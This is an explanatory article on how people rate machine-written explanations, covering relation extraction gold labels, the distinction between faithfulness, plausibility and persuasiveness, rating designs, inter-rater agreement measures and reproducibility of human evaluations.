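# Human Ratings of Machine-Written Explanations: Scoring Against Gold Relation Labels and the Problem of Measuring Faithfulness

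## What is being rated when people rate an explanation?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write text of its own. It can answer a question and explain its answer in ordinary sentences. Researchers often judge how good these explanations are by asking people to score them. A rater may give an explanation full marks because it leads to the correct answer, gets its facts right, seems sensible, or appears to reveal how the model arrived at the answer. An explanation can have some of these merits without the others.

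Relation extraction, a task in natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language), is a convenient example of this because the answers are short and datasets record which ones are correct.

### Relation extraction and gold labels

Relation extraction means naming the relation that a sentence expresses between two marked entities, or saying that there is none. Entities are things a text mentions, such as people, companies, places and dates. *Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text* (2026) writes the task as a function, f: (s, e₁, e₂) → r, where s is the sentence, e₁ and e₂ are the entities, and r is a relation label from a fixed set R.

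In the fixed set used by TACRED, a widely used English dataset, labels about people begin with "per:" and labels about organisations with "org:". There are separate labels for the city and the country of a company's headquarters, so a model that has only identified "this is where the company is based" must still choose between them. The label "no_relation" means that none of the relations on the list holds between the marked pair, though they may well be connected in some way that the list leaves out.

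Natural language inference, a related task, labels pairs of sentences instead of pairs of entities. In one example, the first sentence, called the premise, is "Gadahn is also known as Azzam al-Amriki." If the premise is true, "Gadahn has more than one name" must also be true, so the label is entailment. "Gadahn has never gone by another name" cannot be true if the premise is, so the label is contradiction. "Gadahn plays the piano" could be true or false given the premise, so the label is neutral.

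In both tasks, the gold label is the one that a dataset records as correct. Human annotators usually assign it, and a model's answer counts as right if it matches the gold label.

The Gadahn sentence comes from Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026). *Peeking inside the Black-Box* studies a hard variant of relation extraction in which models are not given the list of labels. A model gets a test sentence and a support sentence, which is the only example of some relation, and must answer Yes or No to whether the two express the same relation. It repeats this with one support sentence per relation. If every answer is No, the prediction is "no_relation".

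In a pilot study with two models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues kept seeing one kind of mistake, which they illustrate with a simplified example. The support sentence is "Gadahn is also known as Azzam al-Amriki", with the gold label per:alternate_name. The test sentence is "Arcandor was known as Karstadt in 2000", with the gold label no_relation. The correct answer is therefore No, but the model answers Yes.

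The correct answer is No whichever two entities the question is about, because Arcandor is a company and the label is for people's names. The model's answer seems plausible because Karstadt is another name for Arcandor. If the question was about those two names, one would expect the label org:alternate_names, which TACRED has. But Guo and colleagues attribute the mistake to the model's focus on "two names in the second sentence" instead of the words that carry the relation, which suggests that the question was about another pair, perhaps a company and the year.

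### Highlights, free text and reasoning traces

An answer like this one can be explained in several ways. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) works with three: highlights, natural language explanations and chain-of-thought reasoning.

A highlight explanation marks the words of the input that mattered most. In the simplest version, every word xᵢ gets an importance score aᵢ. One way to get the scores is to delete or mask each word and measure how far the model's output moves. For the Arcandor mistake, this would probably give high scores to "known as". But "known as" matters in the Arcandor sentence because the same words occur in the Gadahn sentence, and separate scores for single words cannot represent that connection. Sun therefore also considers highlights that score pairs of words, with a value aᵢⱼ for the joint effect of words i and j.

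A free-text explanation is a reason given in ordinary sentences, which can use words and ideas that aren't in the input. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer, usually step by step. The distinction is loose. Guo and colleagues have their models write the explanation before answering Yes or No, so the same text is both. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call both "self-explanations" in *From Plausible to Actionable*. The order still matters, because only a reason written before the answer could have helped produce it. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that asking a model to explain itself can change its answer.

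Researchers use human raters mostly for free-text explanations. For highlights, they can have annotators mark the words that justify the label and then count the overlap with the words the model highlighted. Some datasets also store gold free-text explanations written by people, so the claim in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) that natural language explanations have no such ground truth is a little too strong. But two people can justify the same label in quite different words and even for different reasons, and Herrewijnen and colleagues object to treating one stored explanation as the standard for all the others. Asking a person for a score avoids this problem but leaves open what the score should measure.

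### Five properties that can come apart

A rater might be judging at least five things: whether the explanation supports the gold label, whether its facts are true, whether it seems reasonable to a reader (plausibility), whether it moves a reader to accept the answer (persuasiveness), and whether it accurately reports what led the model to its answer (faithfulness). To see that these differ, we can make up explanations for the Gadahn and Arcandor pair and stipulate what the model did in each case.

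Suppose the model answered Yes because "known as" stands between two names in both sentences, and nothing else entered into it. It then writes:

> Both sentences have "known as" between two names, so they express the same relation.

The answer is wrong and the explanation supports it, but the explanation is faithful and what it reports about the two sentences is true. A rater scoring agreement with the gold label should mark it down. An engineer trying to repair the model would find it very useful, because it shows exactly what went wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the general point that a model may give an incorrect prediction together with a faithful account of how it got there.

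Now take a model that answers No to practically everything. This is less silly than it sounds. The original training data for Guo and colleagues' version of TACRED contain about 768,000 sentence pairs, and only 7,170 of them, under 1%, express the same relation, so a habit of answering No would be right nearly all the time. Shown Gadahn and Arcandor, this model answers No, which is correct, and adds:

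> The first sentence gives another name for a person. The second is about a company, so the relation is different.

Most raters would like this very much. It supports the gold label, its facts are true, and it gives a reason that a person might have given. It is unfaithful all the same, because the difference between people and companies played no part in the answer. The awkward thing is that another model, one that really does check what kind of thing each name belongs to, could write the very same sentences, and from that model they would be faithful. A rater would see no difference between the two. (The rubric that Guo and colleagues gave their own raters covers the summaries of the two sentences and the comparison of their relations, and has no item for the model's inner workings.)

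True facts are a separate matter again. Consider:

> Gadahn is a person, but Karstadt is a city, so the second sentence is about a place.

Karstadt was a German chain of department stores. The explanation still supports the right answer, No, and a reader who doesn't know German shops may find it sensible. It could even be faithful, if the model's answer relied on the same false information about Karstadt. An explanation like this makes claims about the world and, usually by implication, about the model. Faithfulness depends on the claims about the model, which fact-checking doesn't test.

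It works the other way round too:

> Gadahn has a second name, and Arcandor went by a different one in 2000. Both sentences are about alternate names.

Everything in the explanation is true, but its conclusion is still wrong under TACRED's scheme, which has separate labels for the names of people and organisations. Whether the explanation is plausible depends on who reads it. Someone new to the task will probably accept it, while someone who has annotated relations for a month will see the mistake at once. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. A plausibility score therefore always reflects both the explanation and the group of people who read it.

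Persuasiveness is the property that researchers most often fold into another one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, note that the terms in this literature "are not yet standardized" and that what they call plausibility goes elsewhere by the name of persuasiveness. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* still treats the two words as synonyms. There is a good reason to keep them apart, which is that one measures them differently. Plausibility is an opinion, and a researcher can simply ask for it. Persuasiveness is an effect, and to measure it one has to know what a reader would have answered without the explanation. Take this one:

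> A full comparison of the two sentences leaves no doubt that the relation is identical.

An explanation that contains no reason at all should get a low score from a reader asked whether it is reasonable. Yet a reader in a hurry who was leaning towards No might still switch to Yes after reading it. Conversely, an annotator with a month's experience may accept that "both sentences are about alternate names" is sensible reasoning and still answer No.

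The five properties may still be related in practice. False statements tend to look implausible to people who know the facts, and plausible explanations presumably persuade more often. How strongly the properties are related has to be measured, which a study cannot do if it records only a single overall score.

### Accurate to the model or convincing to the reader

Of the five, plausibility and faithfulness have caused the most confusion. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". (They use "interpretation" and "explanation" interchangeably.) Their example of a system with only one of the two is close to the invented cases above. It is a classifier with an added text generator that has learned from explanations written by people. The generator's output will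 be plausible because it resembles what people write, but nothing in its training connects that output to what the classifier does.

They consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The judge takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning and acts on it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because one that looked wrong would at least put the judge on guard.

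Jacovi and Goldberg hold that it should be possible to interpret a model's wrong predictions just as well as its right ones, so they want gold labels kept out of tests of faithfulness. They also want human judgement kept out, for reasons that need a separate discussion. They reject the idea that an explanation is either faithful or not. An explanation in a sentence or two approximates a far more complicated process, so it must lose information, and anyone who looks will find inputs for which it departs from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg instead ask for degrees of faithfulness that specify the method, the model and task, and the inputs. They leave open what exactly counts as a model's "reasoning process", and they say that the field has no standard formal definition of faithfulness.

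A related term is simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets someone predict what the model will answer, often on changed inputs. A person who has read that the model goes by "known as" between two names could guess that it will also answer Yes when the test sentence is "Istanbul was once known as Constantinople". (An older use of the word, which Herman takes from Zachary Lipton, is different: there a model is simulatable if it is simple enough for a person to hold in mind all at once.)

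Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, drew a similar distinction three years before Jacovi and Goldberg, but applied it to methods of producing explanations instead of the explanations themselves. A descriptive strategy produces the explanation that matches the model as closely as its format allows. A persuasive strategy gives up some of that match to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or patience. Herman applies the term even to innocent simplifications. Suppose a decision tree, a branching chart of yes-or-no questions, reproduces a model's behaviour but is forty levels deep, too many for anyone to read. A researcher who cuts it off at level ten has taken a persuasive step, because the chart is now easier to follow but less accurate. Since "persuasive" here describes how someone made an explanation, a persuasive strategy may well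 produce explanations that persuade nobody.

Herman worries about letting human scores decide which explanation methods researchers keep. Studies have found that people understand and trust models more when the models match their expectations. If a person's own picture of the problem is mistaken, then past some point an explanation will score better by resembling the mistake than by resembling the model. Researchers publish the methods with the best scores and others build on them, so the preference becomes part of the methods without anyone having chosen it. In the Arcandor case, a rater who would have told the two sentences apart by asking "person or company?" would probably favor an explanation that does the same, even one from the model that answers No to everything.

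## How is a human evaluation of explanations designed and scored?

Researchers designing a human evaluation of explanations have to decide what to ask, what to show the raters, which answers to allow, whom to recruit, which explanations to include and how to combine the answers. Each decision affects the meaning of a result such as "people found 90% of the model's explanations good."

Three studies made these decisions very differently. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to give a label followed by a reason for it, and had crowdworkers judge the reasons. Two of their datasets, e-SNLI and CoS-E, contain free-text explanations written by people, the first for natural language inference and the second for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In *D-REX*, Albalak, Embar and colleagues (2021) built a system that extracts relations from dialogues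 in the television series *Friends*. It picks out a few words of the dialogue as evidence for each relation, and raters compared its picks with others. In Sun's thesis, three PhD students scored free-text explanations from an ordinary trained model and from three versions of a method that uses highlights to guide the writing.

### What the rater sees and has to answer

Narang and colleagues showed each rater the input, the model's predicted label and the explanation, and asked whether the explanation supported that label. Showing the predicted label rather than the gold label can change the rating. For example, a rater should accept the "known as" explanation for Gadahn and Arcandor next to the model's answer, Yes, but reject it next to the gold label, No.

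Their largest model's 90% score on e-SNLI is therefore the share of its explanations that support its answer, right or wrong. Its answers were right 92.3% of the time, but we can't work out from these two numbers how many examples had both a right answer and a supporting explanation. The share could be anywhere from about 82%, if the two kinds of failure never coincided, to about 90%, if every wrong answer also had an unsupportive explanation.

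Albalak and colleagues gave raters the whole dialogue and a plain sentence stating the relation that the dataset records for two entities. The raters then saw two candidate explanations highlighted in the dialogue and chose the one that better indicated the relation. Because the standard is the dataset's relation, the result measures something close to label alignment. The raters did not judge the model's own answer.

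Sun's raters worked with the predicted label, like Narang's, but scored every explanation on four criteria:

- **Coverage:** the explanation includes the important points that contribute to the label.
- **Non-redundancy:** it contains nothing repeated or irrelevant, and it agrees with common sense.
- **Non-contradiction:** it doesn't contradict the predicted label or the input.
- **Overall quality:** raters consider grammar, readability and clarity.

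The criteria come from work on automated fact-checking. In *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), for instance, two annotators saw a claim, its verdict and two explanations, and ranked the explanations by coverage, non-redundancy, non-contradiction and overall quality.

Two of Sun's criteria measure something other than what their names suggest. Non-redundancy combines brevity with whether the explanation makes sense, so a long, sensible explanation could get the same score as a short one that makes little sense. Under the guidance for overall quality, the lowest scores go to explanations with "many grammatical errors" and the highest to those with perfect grammar and clear language. A rater who followed this guidance exactly would give full marks to a clear, grammatically perfect explanation of the wrong label. It would be safer to read the overall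 quality scores as measuring clarity.

The overview *Natural Language Generation* (2025) describes widespread confusion about the terms for different aspects of text quality. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) analyzed 284 papers in which people evaluated long machine-written texts and found that the aspects they rated varied greatly from study to study. A reader who wants to compare two "coverage" scores therefore has to look up the wording that the raters saw.

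Asking about each quality separately helps when a system can do well on one and poorly on another, because a single question about quality would hide the difference. Luu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Relationships Between Scientific Documents*, had systems write a sentence on how one scientific paper relates to another. In two yes-or-no questions, they asked 37 language researchers whether each sentence was correct and whether it was specific. A sentence saying that one work "extends the ideas" of another may be correct but too vague to be informative. A system that reused sentences from existing papers scored slightly higher than their text generator on specificity (74.8% to 72.3%) but far lower on correctness (46.3% to 64.0%).

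Luu and colleagues also mixed in the gold explanations, which were sentences written by the papers' authors. The raters, who saw only the abstracts, judged just 72.1% of these correct. The generator's 64.0% looks much better against that figure than against 100%.

A model can look better than it is when the reference explanations are weak, though. Narang and colleagues put the datasets' own explanations through the same procedure. On e-SNLI, these scored 78% and the model's scored 90%. On CoS-E, they scored only 16% and the model's scored 30%. Some of the CoS-E dataset's explanations are nonsense, such as "american horror comedy film directed" for a question whose answer is "cooties". Raters rejected 70% of the model's explanations on CoS-E, yet Narang and colleagues summed up their results as "human or super-human" explaining. They are more careful in the paper's conclusion, where they acknowledge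 that the model could be making up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

Researchers also have to decide whether to tell raters where an explanation comes from. In another of Sun's studies, on explanations of why a fact-checking model is uncertain, raters saw three explanations labelled A, B and C, in an order that changed from claim to claim. This stops raters from favouring the new method out of politeness or the first explanation out of tiredness.

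### Scoring, ranking and choosing

A yes-or-no question gives a percentage that is easy to understand, but each rater has to decide alone how good an explanation must be to earn a yes, and an explanation that falls just short counts the same as gibberish.

A scale with more points should capture such differences. Sun's scale ran from 1 to 7 and described three bands: 1 to 3 was "very bad", 3 to 5 was "OK, but not good enough", and 5 to 7 was "good to very good". The bands overlap at 3 and 5, so each of those scores has two possible meanings. Averaging the scores also assumes that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 6 to 7, which nobody has shown.

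On e-SNLI, the four models' average coverage scores ranged from 6.67 to 6.75. Nearly all the scores were at the top of the scale, which left little room to tell the models apart, and the gap of 0.08 between the best and the worst is probably too small to mean much. The students gave lower scores to explanations from ECQA, another dataset of everyday questions. On coverage, the ordinary model scored 5.66, the version guided by highlights of single words scored 5.08, and the version guided by pairs of words scored 5.60. The word-pair version did better than the ordinary model on non-redundancy, scoring 4.82 to its 4.41.

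Choosing between two explanations is easier than putting a number on one, since the rater needs no private standard of what deserves a 5. Albalak and colleagues allowed ties and used this format for three comparisons:

| D-REX's explanation against | Better | Tie | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words from the dialogue | 79.9% | 10.4% | 9.8% |
| A model trained to find relation and explanation together | 38.5% | 52.3% | 9.2% |
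| The gold explanation, where the two differ | 12.1% | 44.3% | 43.7% |

Their statement that raters were 4.2 times more likely to prefer D-REX comes from the second row (38.5 divided by 9.2). This ratio fairly summarizes the cases in which raters had a preference, but in more than half of the cases they had none. Albalak and colleagues also write that raters preferred D-REX more than 90% of the time, which is only possible if ties count as wins.

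Comparing two explanations can't show whether either is good, so Albalak and colleagues also examined 100 explanations one at a time. These came from the system that had won four times as often as it lost in the comparisons, and were written for examples that have no gold explanation in the dataset. Only 34 indicated the right relation between the right entities. Another 19 fitted the relation but applied to a different pair of entities, 18 indicated a different relation, and 29 indicated little or nothing.

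Ranking extends the same idea to three or more explanations. In Sun's study of uncertainty, raters ranked three explanations per claim from 1 (best) to 3. For overall quality, the average ranks were 1.91 and 1.93 for the two versions of the new method and 1.97 for the baseline. Averages like these can result from either a consistent small advantage or a nearly even split of opinions, and telling which requires knowing how much the raters agreed.

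### Choosing the raters and the explanations

Plausibility depends on the reader, so the choice of raters partly determines what an evaluation measures. Crowdworkers can show what members of the public find sensible. Luu and colleagues needed people who could follow technical papers, so they recruited researchers and used only papers from the researchers' own field. Sun's three computer science students are probably better than crowdworkers at spotting a subtle mismatch between explanation and label, but their ratings are poor evidence of what someone outside the field would understand.

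Crowdworkers may also click through without reading. Narang and colleagues split their 100 examples per dataset into batches of ten and hid a question with a known answer in each batch. If a worker got that question wrong or left any blank, they discarded the worker's ratings for the batch and had someone else rate it, until each example had five ratings. This check catches inattentive workers, but not those who read carefully and misunderstand the question.

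The explanations are usually a sample too. With 100 examples, the 12-point gap between the model and the e-SNLI explanations has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 points, if we treat the two sets of ratings as independent. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. How researchers choose the sample also matters. When Albalak and colleagues compared D-REX with the gold explanations, they left out every case in which the two were identical. The 12.1% in the table is therefore the share of disagreements that D-REX won, and we can't tell from it how often the two disagreed.

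Is it better to collect more explanations or more ratings of each? A little algebra helps. Suppose R raters each score the same N explanations. The variance of the average score, which measures how much it would move if one repeated the study with new raters and new explanations, is then approximately

variance = I/N + P/R + E/(N × R)

where I is how much the explanations differ in quality, P is how much the raters differ in strictness, and E is everything else, such as lapses of attention. More explanations shrink the first and last terms but leave P/R alone. With three raters, a third of P remains even after ten thousand explanations. If the same people rate two models, their general strictness cancels out of the comparison, but a liking for one model's style doesn't.

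For a fixed number of ratings, rating more explanations usually makes the average more stable, because I/N shrinks only as N grows. Consistent with this, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating for each of n documents gave more stable rankings of systems than two ratings for each of n/2 documents. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that a fixed number of ratings can give more reproducible results when there are fewer items, with as many as 100 ratings each.

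The two can both be right, because they compare systems in different ways. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of studies by resampling real ratings. For social media comments rated for toxicity, one rating per comment was enough for measures that use only the most common answer, but most measures that compare the whole spread of answers needed between 4 and 40. For conversations rated for safety, where people disagree a lot, even plain accuracy worked best with 40 ratings per conversation. Studies in language research usually collect three to five ratings per item.

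Pandita and colleagues also tested what happens when an analysis ignores that the same person rated many items. With 5,000 ratings of the safety conversations, a difference in accuracy between two simulated models had a p-value of 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for every item, and 0.045 when it kept track of which rater gave each rating. For the toxicity ratings, keeping raters together in batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. These data don't concern explanations, but the same caution applies to Sun's 300 scores per model for each criterion and dataset, which come from only three people.

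### Combining the ratings and measuring agreement

Narang and colleagues counted an explanation as good if at least three of its five raters said so. A majority vote protects against a single careless rater, but it treats a three-to-two split the same as a unanimous verdict. If every explanation in a study got three yeses and two noes, the reported score would be 100%, although 40% of the individual answers were no. Averaging ratings on a point scale can also hide disagreement, because an average of 4 out of 7 could come from raters who all gave middling scores or from raters split evenly between very high and very low scores.

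Researchers therefore report inter-rater agreement next to the scores. The obvious measure is the share of explanations on which two raters gave the same answer. But two people who say yes to nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave the same number of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

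Suppose two raters, Ann and Ben, judge 100 explanations in each of two studies.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 60 | 88 |
| Both say no | 20 | 2 |
| Only Ann says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Only Ben says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Observed agreement pₒ | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement pₑ | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.23 |

In the first study, each rater says yes to 70 explanations and no to 30. By chance, both would say yes with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both no with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so pₑ = 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. In the second study, each rater says yes 93 times, so pₑ = 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.8698, and kappa is 0.0302 / 0.1302, or about 0.23.

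The raters in the second study agree more often than those in the first, but their kappa is less than half as high. Such studies are usually meant to find the bad explanations, and Ann and Ben's answers give little help in deciding which ones to fix, because each rejected seven and only two of those were the same. Some people find the lower kappa absurd and blame the formula. They have a point, since someone who says yes 93 times out of 100 may have read every explanation carefully. It is best to publish all four counts, so that readers can work out whichever figure they need.

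Correcting for chance agreement can change how a published result looks. Luu and colleagues report similar agreement on whether a sentence is specific (69.8%) and whether it is correct (71.4%). If these are raw percentages, and we use the average share of yes answers across the three sources (about 76% for specificity and 61% for correctness), chance agreement would be around 64% and 52%, giving kappas of roughly 0.17 and 0.40. By this estimate, the researchers agreed somewhat more than chance would predict on correctness, but only slightly more on specificity.

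Kappa in this form works for two raters who have both judged everything. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters and copes with missing ratings. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same explanation, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to count a disagreement. For yes-or-no ratings, any difference counts as 1. For ratings on a scale, the researcher can square the difference, so 6 against 7 counts as 1 and 1 against 7 counts as 36. With yes-or-no counting, Ann and Ben's ratings have an alpha of about 0.53 in the first study and 0.24 in the second, almost the same as their kappas.

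The agreement in Sun's two studies is modest. For the three students, average agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.29 to 0.49 on e-SNLI and from 0.18 to 0.44 on ECQA, depending on the criterion. One pair scored −0.02 for overall quality on ECQA. Ratings on e-SNLI clustered near the top of the scale, which may have lowered agreement there, as it does for Ann and Ben in the second study. Clustering can't be the whole explanation, because ECQA ratings were lower, yet agreement on coverage was also lower, at 0.22 compared with 0.39 on e-SNLI.

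In the ranking study, 12 raters covered 40 claims, with three raters ranking the three explanations for each claim. Sun measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Of the 20 values, 18 were below 0.16. Either the three explanations were about equally good or raters wanted different things from them, so the tiny differences in average rank between the new method and the baseline should be read with caution.

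High agreement wouldn't show what the scores measure, either. If raters were asked whether an explanation contains the word "person", kappa would be close to 1, but the scores wouldn't measure quality. Raters can also share a mistake. If none of them has heard of Karstadt, they may all wrongly accept that it is a city. Agreement shows that raters apply some standard consistently, but establishing validity, meaning that this is the standard the researchers intended, requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as known errors planted among the explanations or a task that a good explanation should make easier.

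### Repeating an evaluation

Agreement within one group of raters also doesn't guarantee that another group would reach the same result. The direct test is to repeat the study. Belz, Thomson and colleagues, in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023), reviewed five years of human evaluations in language research and estimated that only about 5% could be repeated from the published information, or 20% with help from the original researchers. Thomson, Reiter and Belz, in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, found flaws in every experiment they had selected for a programme of repetitions. In some, the software had loaded the wrong texts for the raters. In others, researchers had excluded participants on the spur of the moment or reported wrong numbers.

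*ReproHum #0033-3* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024) repeated a study in which two people rated the fluency of 300 machine-written definitions of scientific terms from 1 to 4. The three systems ranked in the same order, but their scores fell from 3.71 to 3.02, from 3.20 to 2.40, and from 2.33 to 1.81. Agreement between the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.63 to 0.45. The original raters had received some undocumented training, and one of them was an author of the original paper. One of the new raters found "fluency" ambiguous and marked definitions down for factual errors. Since even an ordinary word like "fluency" can be ambiguous, raters are unlikely to apply "coverage" more consistently without careful instructions.

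Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, compiled 26 sets of original studies and repetitions. Their main measure of how much the scores changed is a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, corrected for small samples. For example, a system scored 4.71 for readability in the original study and 3.85 in the repetition, on a scale from 1 to 5. Subtracting 1 so that the scale starts at zero gives 3.71 and 2.85. Their standard deviation is 0.61 and their mean is 3.28, so the coefficient is 18.5%, which the correction raises to 26.1%. Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10% good, up to about 30% medium, and higher values poor.

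The readability study was only middling by this measure, but its three systems kept their ranks, as they did in the fluency study. A claim that one model explains better than another is therefore often more reliable than a claim that its explanations deserve 4.7 out of 5. Ranks can still change, as they did when two new people checked scientific definitions for factual errors. The shares of faulty definitions for the three systems went from 16%, 33% and 67% to 57%, 51% and 54%.

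Some designs held up better than others:

- **Number of raters:** of the 14 studies with seven or more raters, 13 had a value below 23.
- **Number of possible answers:** of the nine studies with a value below 11, seven offered at most three answers.
- **Comparing or scoring:** studies in which raters compared texts averaged 16.4, and those in which they scored texts one at a time averaged 23.1.
- **Counting:** the two worst results by far, 84.8 and 149.7, came from studies in which raters counted facts or repetitions.

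These patterns come from a small, mixed collection of studies. None varied one feature while holding the others fixed, and there are exceptions. One study reached an excellent 3.4 with a scale from 1 to 7, but it had 60 raters. In another, an earlier study of coverage in fact-checking explanations by a group whose criteria Sun followed, three people ranked the explanations each time. The value over the original and two repetitions was 28.2, close to the poor range. A design with three raters and a seven-point scale has neither of the features that seem to help most.

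### Judge models in place of raters

A judge model can rate thousands of explanations in an afternoon, but Belz and colleagues used models to supplement human raters rather than replace them. When a repetition contradicted the original study, they gave the same instructions to as many language models as there were human raters per item, to see which result the models' ratings would support.

For the factual errors in definitions, the models' figures were 25%, 35% and 85%, which are much closer to the original 16%, 33% and 67% than to the repetition and put the systems in the original order. In a second case, a comparison of two summarisation systems, the models' results agreed with the original study and one of two repetitions. In a third, on whether rewritten sentences kept their meaning, the models' results fell between the two human results and so didn't show which was more likely to be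 right. Belz and colleagues treat agreement among the models as a sign of which result is more likely to be right. They add that the raters who got the other result did not necessarily do anything wrong, since they may have been an unusual group.

How much weight such a vote deserves depends on the question. Whether a definition contains an error is a matter of fact, and a model with broad knowledge may well judge it better than two people with a search engine. For plausibility, a judge model's score can only be a prediction of what human readers would think, and adding judges doesn't necessarily improve that prediction. The term P/R in the variance formula shrinks with the number of raters only if their quirks are independent, and models trained on much the same text probably share many quirks.

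The prediction has to be checked against human ratings, which is difficult if the humans disagree. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of what AI companions write about themselves, two people with identical instructions agreed on only 58 of 100 pairs when judging whether a new self-observation added anything to the earlier ones. On the stricter question of whether two observations expressed the same realisation, 7 of the 42 pairs with a human consensus label were matches, but the judge model found none.

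## How can one judge whether an explanation agrees with the gold label?

The dataset records the gold label, but an explanation is prose, so one must work out which label it supports before comparing the two. There are several ways to do this, and they can lead to opposite verdicts on the same explanation.

Take an invented sentence, "Lind went up to Balliol in 1931", with the gold label per:schools_attended for Lind and Balliol. (Balliol is a college at Oxford, and "went up" is an old-fashioned way of saying that someone started a degree there.) A good explanation might be:

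> Balliol is an Oxford college, and "went up" means that Lind began a degree there.

A model could also just restate the label:

> The relation is schools attended, because Lind attended this school.

Or it could write something true but vague, which would fit the label per:employee_of equally well:

> Lind spent time at Balliol.

### Showing the rater the label

The simplest method is to show a rater the sentence, the gold label and the explanation, and ask whether the explanation supports the label. Narang and colleagues showed the model's own answer instead, so their scores don't measure agreement with the gold label. This method should catch an explanation that plainly argues for a different label, but it is less good at catching a vague one. A rater who already knows that the label is per:schools_attended will easily read "spent time at Balliol" as "studied at Balliol" and approve it.

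Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, compared four systems that answer questions about images and explain their answers. To make raters think, they had each crowdworker answer the question first, and they discarded the rating if the worker got it wrong. The worker then judged whether the explanation justified the answer, choosing yes, weak yes, weak no or no, worth 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 points.

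Workers also ticked any shortcomings they noticed. The most common complaint, for about a quarter of each system's explanations, was that they didn't sufficiently justify the answer. So people who know the answer can still notice a missing reason, at least when asked to look for one. It is less certain that they would notice when a reason fits two neighbouring labels, which are common in relation extraction.

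### Hiding the label

A vague explanation is easier to detect if the rater doesn't know the label and has to infer it. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* on political claims from PolitiFact, where journalists publish a long report, a short summary and a verdict for each claim. They built two systems that pick four sentences from the long report as an explanation. One learned only to choose sentences resembling the journalists' summaries, and the other also learned to predict the verdict.

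Annotators read a claim with one explanation and gave a verdict, first as true or false and then on PolitiFact's six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire". They could also answer that the explanation contained too little information. Each annotator labelled 80 explanations, and two annotators labelled each one. The summaries couldn't simply announce the verdict, because the dataset leaves out sentences with words that indicate it. For true or false, the results were:

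| | Journalists' summary | System trained on summaries | System trained on summaries and verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both annotators gave the right verdict | 40.3% | 23.7% | 30.0% |
| Both gave the same wrong verdict | 6.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Both found too little information | 6.5% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| The annotators disagreed | 46.8% | 40.0% | 42.5% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

(Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance, like Cohen's kappa, but works for more than two raters.)

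Agreement between the annotators was highest for the system with the fewest right verdicts, partly because both found a quarter of its explanations uninformative, which counts as agreement. When both gave the same verdict of true or false, that verdict was right 86% of the time for the journalists' summaries, 68% for the system trained on summaries alone and 77% for the other system.

The six-step scale was much harder. Even with the journalists' summaries, both annotators chose the right verdict only 20.8% of the time, and they disagreed 67.5% of the time. This is discouraging for relation extraction, which has many more labels, though "city of headquarters" and "country of headquarters" are probably easier to tell apart than "half true" and "mostly true".

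A later experiment shows how much the result can depend on who is guessing. In *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing*, Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein (2021) asked two annotators to choose true, false or insufficient for 30 unedited explanations and 30 that a program had rewritten to be more readable. On the unedited PolitiFact explanations, one annotator matched the recorded verdict 20 times and the other 11 times. Jolly and colleagues report these results as 80% and 44%, leaving out the five explanations that each annotator found insufficient. Including them gives 67% and 37%.

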